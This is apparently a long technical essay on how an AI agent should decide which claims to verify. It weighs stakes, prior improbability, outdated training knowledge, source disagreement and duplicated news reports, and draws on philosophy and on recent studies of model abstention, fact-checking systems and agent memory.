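The hardest case is a trivial error that reaches millions of people. Suppose 5% of listed shop closing times are wrong, and a wrong time does 0.1 units of harm to one person, on the scale where a wrong dose does 1,000. Phoning the shop to confirm the time would then prevent an average of 0.005 units of harm per user. If the burden of making the call is 5 units, the call is worthwhile once more than 1,000 people get the answer. An agent that starts afresh in every conversation would consider only one user each time and never make the call, even if a million people asked, so the operator has to notice the repetition and share the result.

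Having more users doesn't make a bad check worthwhile, however. Suppose leaving out a correct closing time also does 0.1 of harm to each person. The earlier example check, which catches 80% of false claims and flags 5% of true ones, then prevents 0.004 of harm per user but causes 0.00475 through false alarms. Dropping every claim it flags therefore does slight net harm to each user on average, and the total grows in proportion to the number of users. More users do spread the cost of checking, so the operator can afford a check that makes fewer mistakes.

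This arithmetic also assumes that small losses add up. On these numbers, a million wasted trips are as bad as a hundred wrong doses, and many people would reject that comparison. The formula can't settle whether they are right, because whoever chose the losses had already decided how the two harms compare.

### How professional fact-checkers choose

Human fact-checkers also have to choose which claims to check, and they can check far fewer than an AI agent can. Sehat, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 professionals from 15 countries about how they choose. Nearly all said they couldn't check every important claim. All of them gave priority to claims that could cause physical harm, such as false medical advice or rumours that might provoke an attack. They also considered how far a claim was likely to spread because, as one put it, "even a small harm can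 get amplified".

Few of the fact-checkers had a systematic method for choosing claims, and most relied on their own judgement and discussions with colleagues. Some of their reasons had little to do with stakes. Certain social media platforms paid per completed check, and popular topics attracted readers. The fact-checkers avoided predictions, vague statements and other claims they couldn't settle, and postponed claims that would take too long to check. They also left some false claims alone because few people had seen them and a fact-check would publicize them.

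The two teams in Procter and colleagues' study worked in a similar way. One editor considered a claim's spread, its severity, and whether a celebrity or the fact-check itself might amplify it. A piece about the drug ivermectin was delayed for months, until more people began acting on the same claim and rushing out to buy the drug.

Sehat and colleagues turned their findings into FABLE, a questionnaire with five dimensions. An agent that answers one person's question can use some of these dimensions more easily than others.

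| Dimension | What makes a false claim more urgent to fact-check | For an agent serving one user |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | It feeds a larger story that erodes trust in institutions or other people | Matters little for a single answer |
| Actionability | It pushes people to act, or identifies someone they could harm | Central: will the user act on it, and can anyone undo the result? |
| Believability | A particular community will tend to believe it and can't easily find a correction | Useful: would this user notice the error? |
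| Likelihood of spread | People with large followings are sharing it | Matters if many users get the same claim, or the user will publish it |
| Exploitativeness | It plays on fear, or targets children or the elderly | Useful: how badly would an error hurt this user? |

FABLE does not produce a total score. A fact-checker can say that of two similar health claims, the one more people have seen is more urgent. But the framework provides no way to compare a post claiming that a COVID-19 vaccine makes women infertile with a candidate's accusation of sexual assault against a rival. Sehat and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how different kinds of harm compare. If an agent has to divide one budget among all its claims, someone has to assign numbers, or at least ranks, to harms that professionals prefer to discuss case by case. FABLE has also had little testing. Four fact-checking professionals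 worked through the questionnaire and liked it, but nobody measured whether it led to better choices.

Researchers have tried to automate this first step by training classifiers to recognise "check-worthy" claims. Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) assembled 123,722 labelled texts in 16 languages for *MultiCW*. A claim counts as check-worthy if it has implications for matters like health or public policy, is controversial, could influence people, or comes from a powerful source. Opinions, trivia and common knowledge don't count, nor do claims that would do little damage if false, such as the paper's example, "The shop on 5th Street closes at 9 PM."

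That label is sensible for a newspaper, but if the shop is a pharmacy and the user needs an inhaler tonight, the closing time may be the most important claim in the answer. Hyben and colleagues also labelled a set of Wikipedia sentences not check-worthy because they considered Wikipedia common knowledge. A classifier trained on these labels might treat a maximum dose as not worth checking because it reads like an encyclopaedia entry.

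A fact-checker also starts with claims that already look suspicious, whereas most of what an agent retrieves is probably true, so false alarms are a bigger problem for the agent. But the agent often knows who is asking and why, and can ask if it doesn't. It can also check a false claim privately, without publicizing it. Severity and the likelihood of action are therefore the fact-checkers' criteria that best suit an agent, provided it applies them to the user's decision.

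### Do stakes change what the agent knows?

Philosophers have long argued over whether higher stakes make it harder to know something or only make it more sensible to check. The standard example comes from Keith DeRose's *Contextualism and Knowledge Attributions* (1992). A couple drive to their bank on a Friday to deposit their pay and find a long queue. The husband found the bank open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he suggests coming back tomorrow. If little depends on the deposit, it seems right to say he knows the bank will be open. If instead an important cheque will bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday, and his wife points out that banks change their hours, it seems right for him to admit that he doesn't know, even though his evidence about the bank is the same.

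According to DeRose, the word "know" sets a higher standard in some conversations than in others, much as "tall" does when people are talking about basketball players. Jason Stanley goes further in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), arguing that whether the husband knows depends partly on what is at stake for him, whatever words anyone uses. Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment. Its opponents hold that knowledge depends only on things like truth and evidence, and that stakes affect what the husband should do.

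Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath gave the main argument for encroachment in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002). Roughly, if you know something, you may act on it. When little is at stake, the husband knows that the bank will be open, so he may drive home. When the cheque is about to bounce, he shouldn't just drive home, so he doesn't know that the bank will be open. Since his evidence is the same in both cases, the stakes must affect whether he knows.

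Opponents usually dispute the link between knowing and acting. In an example by Jessica Brown (2008), a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the left kidney. Before operating that afternoon, she stops to read the notes. A student asks whether she knows which kidney it is. A nurse answers that of course she does, but she shouldn't operate without checking. The nurse's reply sounds natural, which is a problem for the view that needing to check shows that someone doesn't know. Encroachment also implies that the husband could regain his knowledge if someone cancelled the cheque, without learning anything about the bank.

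Ángel Pinillos (2012) asked people how many times a student must proofread an essay before he knows it has no typos. The median answer was two when typos didn't matter and five when one could make him lose his scholarship. This difference may not be evidence for encroachment, the view that whether someone knows something depends partly on the stakes, because Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer (2015) got a similar pattern when they replaced "knows" with "believes". People may have been saying how often he ought to proofread.

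Richard Rudner made a related argument about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

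Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to the people who will use the result. Rudner had anticipated this by arguing that reporting a probability of 95% means accepting that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a statement about it. Heather Douglas (2000) later argued that scientists can't hand over every judgement, because they make many early on, for instance when they classify an ambiguous tissue sample.

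An agent's builder can leave the question about knowledge open, since both sides agree that the husband should check. Jeffrey's advice is useful for stored notes. If an agent marks a claim "verified" after a check that was good enough for a casual question, it may later rely on the same note for a prescription. If the note instead gives the probability, the source and the date, the agent can decide whether to check again based on the next user's stakes. This also keeps stakes out of $p$, which matters because the formula already multiplies $p$ by $L$ and would count them twice. But Rudner and Douglas are partly right too, because a briefing that attached a probability to each of 364 claims would be unreadable. The agent has to state most of them without one and judge which claims it can treat that way.

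### Telling a model what an error costs

If models responded well to stakes, a builder could state in the prompt how serious an error would be. Researchers have mostly tested how models respond to stakes with factual questions that models answer from memory, where the cautious option is to decline to answer.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is at least

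$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty $\lambda$ of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is more than 99% confident. This is the same choice as relying on a claim or dropping it, with $L = \lambda$ and $M = 1$. On three sets of questions, including the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, the models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose to 100. Adding an instruction for the models to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

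The models' stated confidence did contain some useful information about their errors. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence, all ten models they tested on Humanity's Last Exam scored better. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. But every score was still below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question, because the stated confidence was too high for the threshold to help enough.

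In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) also varied the reward for abstaining. Their main tests used 14,267 questions and a model set to minimal reasoning. They call the model GPT-5 mini, but an appendix gives its identifier as gpt-5.5. A small reward for "I don't know" had a large effect, while the size of the penalty for errors had very little. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, 41.8% of the model's answers were wrong when the penalty for an error was 1 point, and 42.5% when it was 100. At the higher penalty, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure.

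Adding five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, helped more than the hundredfold penalty. This reduced the share of wrong answers from 41.8% to 35.5%. The model also answered 56% of questions, down from 69%, so it withheld more correct answers.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of stakes from the effect of wording. The prompts stated a threshold, such as 75%, below which the model should abstain. Some also included a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 questions. At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the higher threshold also made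 the models abstain slightly less.

The table compares what each change should have done with what it did. The thresholds for Zong and colleagues follow from their payoffs.

| Change to the prompt | Study | Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for an error raised from 0 to 1 | Zong and colleagues | 0% → 50% | 88% → 85% |
| Reward of 0.2 for abstaining added | Zong and colleagues | 50% → 60% | 85% → 69% |
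| That reward raised to 0.8 | Zong and colleagues | 60% → 90% | 69% → 65% |
| All payoffs multiplied by 1,000 | Zong and colleagues | 70% → 70% | 69% → 67% |
| "I abstain" line added | Moon | 75% → 75% | 80% → 9% |
| Threshold raised, line present | Moon | 50% → 90% | 7% → 8% |

The largest change in behaviour came from adding a line that should have had no effect. A builder who added it and saw the model abstain far more often might wrongly conclude that the model was responding to the stakes.

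Moon's models had at most 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the strongest current systems, and Wang and colleagues tested models from 2025. Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier work by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty was stated in the prompt, and built it into training instead, which a later section covers.

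For now, it seems safer to have the model estimate its confidence and let ordinary code apply the threshold. Moon tried this with estimates corrected against known answers, and the share of questions answered fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%. But the correction didn't always transfer. When Moon calibrated the method on one set of questions and tested it on another, it did worse at the 75% threshold than abstaining every time.

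All these experiments measure abstention, which is only a proxy for checking. The models could not look anything up, so they could not respond to higher stakes by working harder. Higher stakes can also change how much an agent should check without changing how often it should abstain. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 leaves the right threshold for abstaining unchanged, so the nearly flat result in the table is correct behaviour. But it also makes a check worth 1,000 times as much, raising its value from 35.25 to 35,250 for the dose in the earlier example. If a check takes no more effort than before, a sensible agent would check far more and abstain just as often, and an experiment that counted only abstentions would not detect the change.

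There is less evidence about effort itself. *Artificial Effort* (2026) argues that incentive language has no effect on language models because each query triggers a fixed computation, so they "have no effort margin to adjust". But an agent that chooses between one search and ten does have an effort margin. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the threat of losing money increased effort more than the promise of earning it in every model except Llama 3, although the effects of such prompts varied a lot between models.

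Models can also respond to the size of the payoff numbers when the stakes haven't changed. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing only the units of the payoffs in a game moved one model's rate of cooperation by up to 0.636, on a scale from 0 to 1. The five models often moved in opposite directions. A builder who wrote "an error here costs $10,000" into a prompt could therefore get more checking from one model and less from another.

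*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) is more relevant here because it examines how agents with a limited checking budget treat inherited notes. It finds that outdated constraints can go unchecked. In the medical example, such a constraint might be an old note that none of the clinic's patients has kidney disease.

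## Novelty, familiarity and outdated claims

Stakes determine how much damage a false claim would do, while novelty affects $p$, the probability that the claim is false. A claim can be new to an agent in different ways, but of these, only improbability is a strong reason to check harder.

A claim is improbable if it conflicts with what the agent already had reason to believe. Few medicines halve mortality, so the news story's claim about the trial is improbable. Other claims are merely unfamiliar, because the model's training data contained nothing about them. The founding year of a small drug maker may be unfamiliar, but 1987 is an ordinary year for a company to start. A claim may also have become true only recently, as when a regulator lowers a dose limit from 40 mg to 20 mg. The new limit would conflict with an older model's knowledge, which was correct when its training ended.

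An improbable claim has a higher $p$. An unfamiliar claim may not, but a model that knows nothing about the subject can't notice an error in it. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes how a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, which ChatGPT and Gemini soon repeated as true. The models can't have learned these claims in training, and presumably nothing they had learned contradicted them. When a claim is unfamiliar, the agent should judge the source and ignore its own lack of surprise. When a fact may have changed recently, the agent mainly needs a current source, which it can often find with one search.

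### How much evidence a surprising claim needs

Suppose a news source reports an event with probability 0.9 if it happened and 0.05 if it didn't. Let $q$ be the probability that the event happened, as judged before reading the report. By Bayes' rule, the probability after reading it is

$$\frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.05\,(1-q)}$$

The report raises a $q$ of 50% to 95%, but a $q$ of 1% to only 15%, even though the source is equally good in both cases. When events are rare, its false reports can outnumber its true ones, as with flags on rare errors. Of 10,000 possible events that each have a 1% chance, it would report 90 that happened and 495 that didn't.

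This difference can make the same check far more valuable. Suppose that including a false trial result or leaving out a true one would each lose 1,000, and that reading the journal article catches 99% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. By the earlier formula, reading it is worth about 5 if the claim is 95% likely to be true and 138 if it is 15% likely. The less thorough check from the dose example would be worth nothing for the surprising claim, because it couldn't change the agent's decision.

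But effort shouldn't keep rising with novelty. If a claim has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true after the agent has read the report, even a perfect check is worth only 0.01 on these numbers, so the agent should drop the claim without checking it. Checks are worth most when the agent could reasonably either use the claim or drop it.

David Hume similarly argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. For the news source above, one report makes an event more likely than not only if the event's prior probability was above about 5.3%.

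The main objection to Hume's comparison came from Richard Price in 1767. Newspapers often report improbable things, such as the winning number in a lottery, and we rightly believe them. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and a newspaper prints the correct number 95% of the time. Any particular number had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, yet the printed number is 95% likely to be right, because a mistaken newspaper could have printed any of the 999,999 losing numbers and was very unlikely to print this one. Bayes' rule can accommodate both cases, but Hume's comparison fails if it includes only how improbable the event was and how often the witness is wrong. An agent also has to consider how likely the source would be to make this particular claim if it were false.

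The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a shorter maxim, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Under Bayes' rule, this means that the less probable a claim is beforehand, the more strongly the evidence has to favour it. Several ordinary pieces of evidence can be enough. Six reports like the one above would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million claim to 97% if their errors were independent. The usual objection is that the maxim doesn't define "extraordinary", so people can use it to dismiss anything that contradicts their existing views. This is a serious problem for language models, whose views may be years old.

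### Estimating surprise from a model

A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities can be used to estimate how surprising a claim is. Asking the model whether the claim is true and looking at the probabilities of its possible answers is more informative than looking up the probabilities of the claim's words. Word probabilities can mislead, as Price's lottery shows. A model may give "1987" a low probability simply because a company could have started in many other years.

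Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, use this method in a system called PCC. It adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "true", giving $p_T$, and of all those that mean "false", giving $p_F$. The model's certainty is usually

$$\tau = |p_T - p_F|$$

If $p_T$ is 0.55 and $p_F$ is 0.45, certainty is only 0.1. The one odd exception is that PCC sets certainty to 1 if the two most likely tokens mean the same thing, such as "True" and "true". It would do so even if those tokens had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.32 and "False" had 0.28, although the formula would give 0.44.

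PCC also tests whether the model's explanations are consistent. It has the model write several explanations assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false. A smaller model then estimates how strongly the explanations in each pair contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average estimate. If the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct answer should say "Canberra" under either assumption, while one that hasn't may argue for whichever side the prompt suggests.

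The system then chooses one of four treatments:

| | Explanations mostly agree | Explanations often contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| Model is certain | Answer from memory | Search for the point on which they conflict most |
| Model is uncertain | Ask the model what information is missing, then search for it | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time |

Wang, Khalid and colleagues compared PCC with four other fact-checking systems. With GPT-4o, PCC scored highest on all three test sets, for both true and false claims. The most direct comparison is with FIRE, which uses the model's stated confidence to determine whether to search. On false claims that combine several facts, PCC raised F1 from 0.66 to 0.76. On false scientific claims it raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.62, but that test had only 187 claims in total, so the difference could easily be chance. PCC helped the weak GPT-3.5-turbo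 most, raising its score on one set of false claims from 0.23 to 0.66. For GPT-4.1, the same score rose only from 0.65 to 0.68, so current models may gain less.

The paper also measured how far each kind of confidence differed from accuracy. PCC's combined score was closer to accuracy than the model's stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and test set. For GPT-4o-mini on the multi-fact claims, the average gap fell from 39 percentage points to 21. But the combined score was the best of the four measures in only five combinations. Consistency alone was best in nine, and certainty alone was worse than stated confidence in seven. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model argue both sides.

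It is less clear how much work PCC saves. The paper says the system searches more efficiently but gives no search counts or costs, and writing and comparing all those explanations also takes computation. When the model was certain but inconsistent, searching for the point of conflict beat a longer, general search on all three test sets. When the model was uncertain but consistent, the paper's text and table give different winners on two of the three.

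PCC's measure also differs slightly from surprise. If a model gives "false" a probability of 0.98 and "true" 0.02, the claim counts as very surprising, but the model's certainty is 0.96. If the model's explanations also agree, PCC rejects the claim without searching, which saves effort when the model is right. The test sets date from 2020 to 2023, before most of the models came out, so they don't show how well PCC works when the world has changed since training.

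### When the model's knowledge is out of date

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A model with older training data would have good reason to doubt a report of the proof. People claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If one such claim in 1,000 is correct, a report from the news source in the earlier example would raise the probability that the proof is correct to only 1.8%. The model would probably also be certain that the problem was open and give consistent explanations, so PCC would have it answer from memory.

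One search could have settled the question within a day. Alpöge had found the proof with help from the AI model Claude and written it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several programs in different languages then checked the proof itself. If a wrong proof had even a one-in-a-million chance of passing all these checks, the result would raise the probability of a claim from 1 in 1,000 to 99.9%. More newspaper stories about the announcement would add very little by comparison.

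However, an agent has to look at dates when it searches. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, published before the proof, says that the Riemann hypothesis is no closer to being solved. This was reasonable at the time, but an agent that found the article later could mistake it for confirmation of its own outdated knowledge.

Chatbots have made this kind of mistake with ordinary news. In January 2026, a few hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several of them about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that such claims were probably misinformation. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

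CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article from a journalism research centre at Columbia University, reports that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later by searching the web. The model had almost certainly not been retrained in between, so inconsistent decisions about when to search are a more likely cause than the age of the training data, which *Wired* blamed. Perplexity's spokesperson said that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer computational resources. If that is right, the system did less work on the question because it was surprising, when it needed only a quick search.

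Models can respond well to a surprising claim if they can check it themselves. The blogger minimaxir (2026) showed several models a formula that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing conjecture in algebra, and told them that a cat had typed it. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that the conjecture was still open at its knowledge cutoff. GLM 5.2 was also sceptical, but it worked through the formula and accepted that it might be a real counterexample. Muse Spark 1.1 advised checking it with a computer algebra program.

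The opposite mistake is to accept a familiar claim that is no longer true. This is harder to prevent because the claim doesn't seem surprising. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, had changed its verdict. In 2011, for example, there was too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, the evidence suggested they may help a little. Eight models, released between 2023 and January 2025, gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

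There were only three possible verdicts, so random guessing would pick the outdated one a third of the time, which makes those rates less striking than they seem. Still, the models were poor at telling current medical knowledge from old, and six of the eight matched the outdated verdicts slightly better than the latest ones. Most of the latest verdicts dated from before 2023, so a training cutoff can't explain all the errors. Vladika and colleagues suggest that older findings have had longer to spread across the web, and they found that the titles of older reviews appeared more often in the training data of one open model.

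An agent therefore needs a reason to search that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. It can ask whether a claim is of a kind that changes, such as an office holder, a price, a dose limit or the status of an open problem, and how recent its own information is. The second question is hard to answer exactly, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff. The release date is a safer limit, since the model's weights usually stay fixed after that. For anything later, the agent should search no matter how confident the model is. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports a sharp drop in fact-checking accuracy when models judge claims from after their training data ends.

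### When to check a claim again

A stored claim can also go out of date after an agent has checked it. If $p_0$ is the chance that the claim was false just after the check, and $s$ is the chance each year that a true claim of this kind stops being true, then after $t$ years the chance that it is false is about

$$p_t = 1 - (1-p_0)(1-s)^t$$

In the earlier example, the 40 mg limit passed a check, which lowered the chance that it was wrong from 5% to 1.1%. If regulators revise 2% of such limits each year, that chance is back to 5% after two years, and a second check is as worthwhile as the first. The founding year won't change, so the age of that claim is no reason to recheck it. Medical conclusions can change often. The verdict changed for a third of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once.

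Age is only a rough guide to whether a claim is outdated, though, because a claim can become false the day after the agent checks it. An agent may do better by recording what each conclusion depends on. For example, it might store the note "40 mg is safe for this patient", based on the medicine's current label and a normal kidney test. If a later test shows kidney failure, the agent should reconsider the note, even if the medicine doesn't appear in the test result.

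In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a memory system called Tether that does this for agents that publish software and other files. In one example, a software library passes verification because a model it uses passes, and that model passes because its signing key is valid. Many conversations later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key, and then asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory still contains a note that the library passed, and the request doesn't mention the key.

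Tether stores the result of each check with links to the exact versions of everything the result depends on. Before the agent reads a result, a simple program follows those links through the whole memory. If anything along the chain has failed or has a newer version mentioned in the memory, the program marks the result as unsettled. The agent sees only that it no longer has a valid result and needs to check again.

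The main test used 720 simulated requests to publish a total of 2,903 items, some of which depended on something that had failed. The table compares Tether with checking everything, with a memory that stored the same facts without links, and with a simpler rule that discards every earlier pass after any failure.

| Method | Items published despite a failed dependency | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
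| Check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Memory without links | 62% | 0.27 |
| Discard every earlier pass after a failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether ran 2.54 checks per request, 37% fewer than the 4.05 used when checking everything. The reduction came mainly from items that no failure had affected, for which the agent ran only 0.15 checks each. The ordinary memory still published 25% of the items with a failed dependency, even when it could read and update its whole store at once instead of a small selection of notes.

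The system sometimes triggers unnecessary checks. It withdrew 9.6% of the passing results that were still valid, because a newer version of something they depended on had appeared. A fresh check doesn't clear the warning about the newer version, so the agent may have to repeat the check every time it uses the old one.

A missing link is more dangerous, because the old result still looks valid. In the main test, users stated each dependency in the same conversation as the check, and Tether recorded nearly all of them. In a smaller test, the agent published 9.4% of the items with a failed dependency when users mentioned the dependencies in a conversation before the check, and 22.1% when they mentioned them in a later one. A weaker model missed more links and failures, and published 30% of the items with a failed dependency even when users stated the dependencies in the same conversation as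 the check.

These were simulated conversations that stated every dependency. A web page about a medicine rarely lists the trials, label editions and assumptions behind each sentence, so an agent would have to infer many of the links. Wang, Wu and colleagues advise an agent to check everything if its record of these links is incomplete and even one failure would be unacceptable. For the medical agent, that means checking the current label and the patient's latest kidney test before it fills in a prescription, even if its notes list 40 mg as safe.

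## Disagreement between sources and what agents do with it

Disagreement between sources is the third reason to check a claim more carefully, after stakes and novelty. Suppose the agent looks up the dose again and finds 40 mg on one page and 20 mg on another. The dose limit is the one the regulator set most recently, so one page may be out of date, and the conflict doesn't mean that experts disagree.

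Contestedness is how much informed sources disagree about a claim, whether or not the agent has retrieved sources that show the disagreement. For example, specialists might be split over whether a medicine helps people over 80, while all five pages in the agent's notes recommend it. Sometimes a page is wrong because somebody wrote it to mislead. Such a page may contradict others, or it may be the only one on its subject.

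*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a study of contradictory search results, sorts conflicts into five categories by their cause. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses the same categories. The table applies them to the medical briefing.

| Category | Example | What more checking can do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One page gives 40 mg a day, another 20 mg twice a day | Very little |
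| Complementary information | The limit is 40 mg for healthy adults and 20 mg for patients with kidney failure | Find out which applies |
| Outdated information | An old page gives 40 mg and the current label 20 mg | Settle the question by date |
| Misinformation | A seller's page recommends 80 mg | Settle the question with the official label |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Two trials disagree, or doctors disagree about whether the benefit justifies the side effects | Perhaps explain the trials, but not settle the doctors' dispute |

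Models often respond badly to conflicting opinions, where a good answer presents the opposing views neutrally. Gemini Flash 2.5 Thinking responded as the study expected in only 36.2% of these cases, compared with 83.3% for complementary information. Describing the categories in the prompt raised the figure for conflicting opinions to 69.8%. Giving the model the correct category raised it to 87.9%, so the model could usually report a dispute properly once the dispute was identified.

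### When every page agrees

An agent can easily miss a dispute, because agreement among the pages it retrieved is often weak evidence that experts agree. Agreement is stronger evidence when the pages are chosen independently. Suppose a question has a 30% chance of being contested, and that pages split evenly between two sides if it is contested and all agree otherwise. Five independently chosen pages on a contested question would all agree only about 6% of the time, so finding five that agree lowers the chance of a dispute from 30% to about 3%.

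If the five pages are copies of one article, however, they would agree whether or not the claim is disputed, and the chance of a dispute stays at 30%. The search query can cause a similar problem. An agent that searches for "benefits of" the medicine might get favourable pages 90% of the time even if opinion is evenly split. Five favourable pages would then lower the chance of a dispute only to 20%. A search for criticism of the claim would be more informative than another five pages from the same query.

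### Disputes about values

More checking can't settle every dispute. Suppose an agent is writing a briefing on whether a health service should pay for a medicine. It can check the price and confirm that the medicine saved three patients in a hundred, but the answer also depends on what else the money could buy and how much each option matters. Some philosophers think claims about what matters are true or false, but even they wouldn't expect an agent to prove them by searching the web.

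The value formula from earlier therefore doesn't apply to the claim that the service should pay, because no available check has a meaningful detection rate for it. Checking can still improve how the briefing describes the dispute. After one search, the agent might write that the service should fund the medicine. After five, it might report that patient groups favour funding, that some health economists object to the price, and that both accept the trial result. The doctor can still reach a different conclusion from the agent's.

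This approach can go wrong if an agent uses it for factual disputes. The category "conflicting opinions or research outcomes" includes these along with differences of opinion. But two trials can disagree because one was larger or enrolled sicker patients, and the agent can check for such differences. It should also find out how common each view is, because giving two sides equal space would mislead the doctor if 95 of 100 specialists were on one side.

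### How much another source is worth

When a claim is true or false, agreement between sources can be strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 9, or 10%, before the agent reads anything. Each source is four times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. With $k$ independent sources, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4^k$$

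Three independent sources raise the odds that a claim is true to 64 to 9, a probability of 88%. If the second and third sources copied the first, they add no evidence, so the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. An agent that mistook the copies for independent sources would be almost three times as confident as it should be. It could correct this with a single search that traced the three pages to one press release. Finding one independent source would then raise the probability to 64%.

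Many sources are partly independent. Two journalists may start from the same press release, for example, and then phone different experts. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of $\rho$. Together, $k$ of them are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5, which in our example gives a probability of about 47%. Even an unlimited number would be worth only two independent sources, so the probability could never exceed 64%. The formula is only approximate for claims that are true or false. Shao and colleagues calculated the exact value for one such case with a correlation of 0.3, and three agreeing reports were worth 1.70 independent ones, compared with 1.88 by the formula.

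### Copies in the news and in prompts

Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared owners and syndication. The true share is probably higher, since the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and would have missed many of the originals.

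They then tested whether four models treat copies as confirmation. The models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The table shows how often they accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | Three reports in different words | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
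| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so accepting a false one wasn't necessarily a mistake. The two small models erred by becoming much more confident after seeing reprints, even when a note identified them as reprints. Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted for the note, but too much. With the note, it rejected every claim, including the true ones, even though three reprints are still as much evidence as one report and it had accepted 64% of claims based on a single report.

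Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Schuster and colleagues in which repeating a claim reversed the preference for credible sources across 13 open models.

One remedy is to remove copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each lie appeared once and then in ten copies. Giving the model only one report from each group of detected copies reduced the share of lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of truths it accepted by at most 4.2 points.

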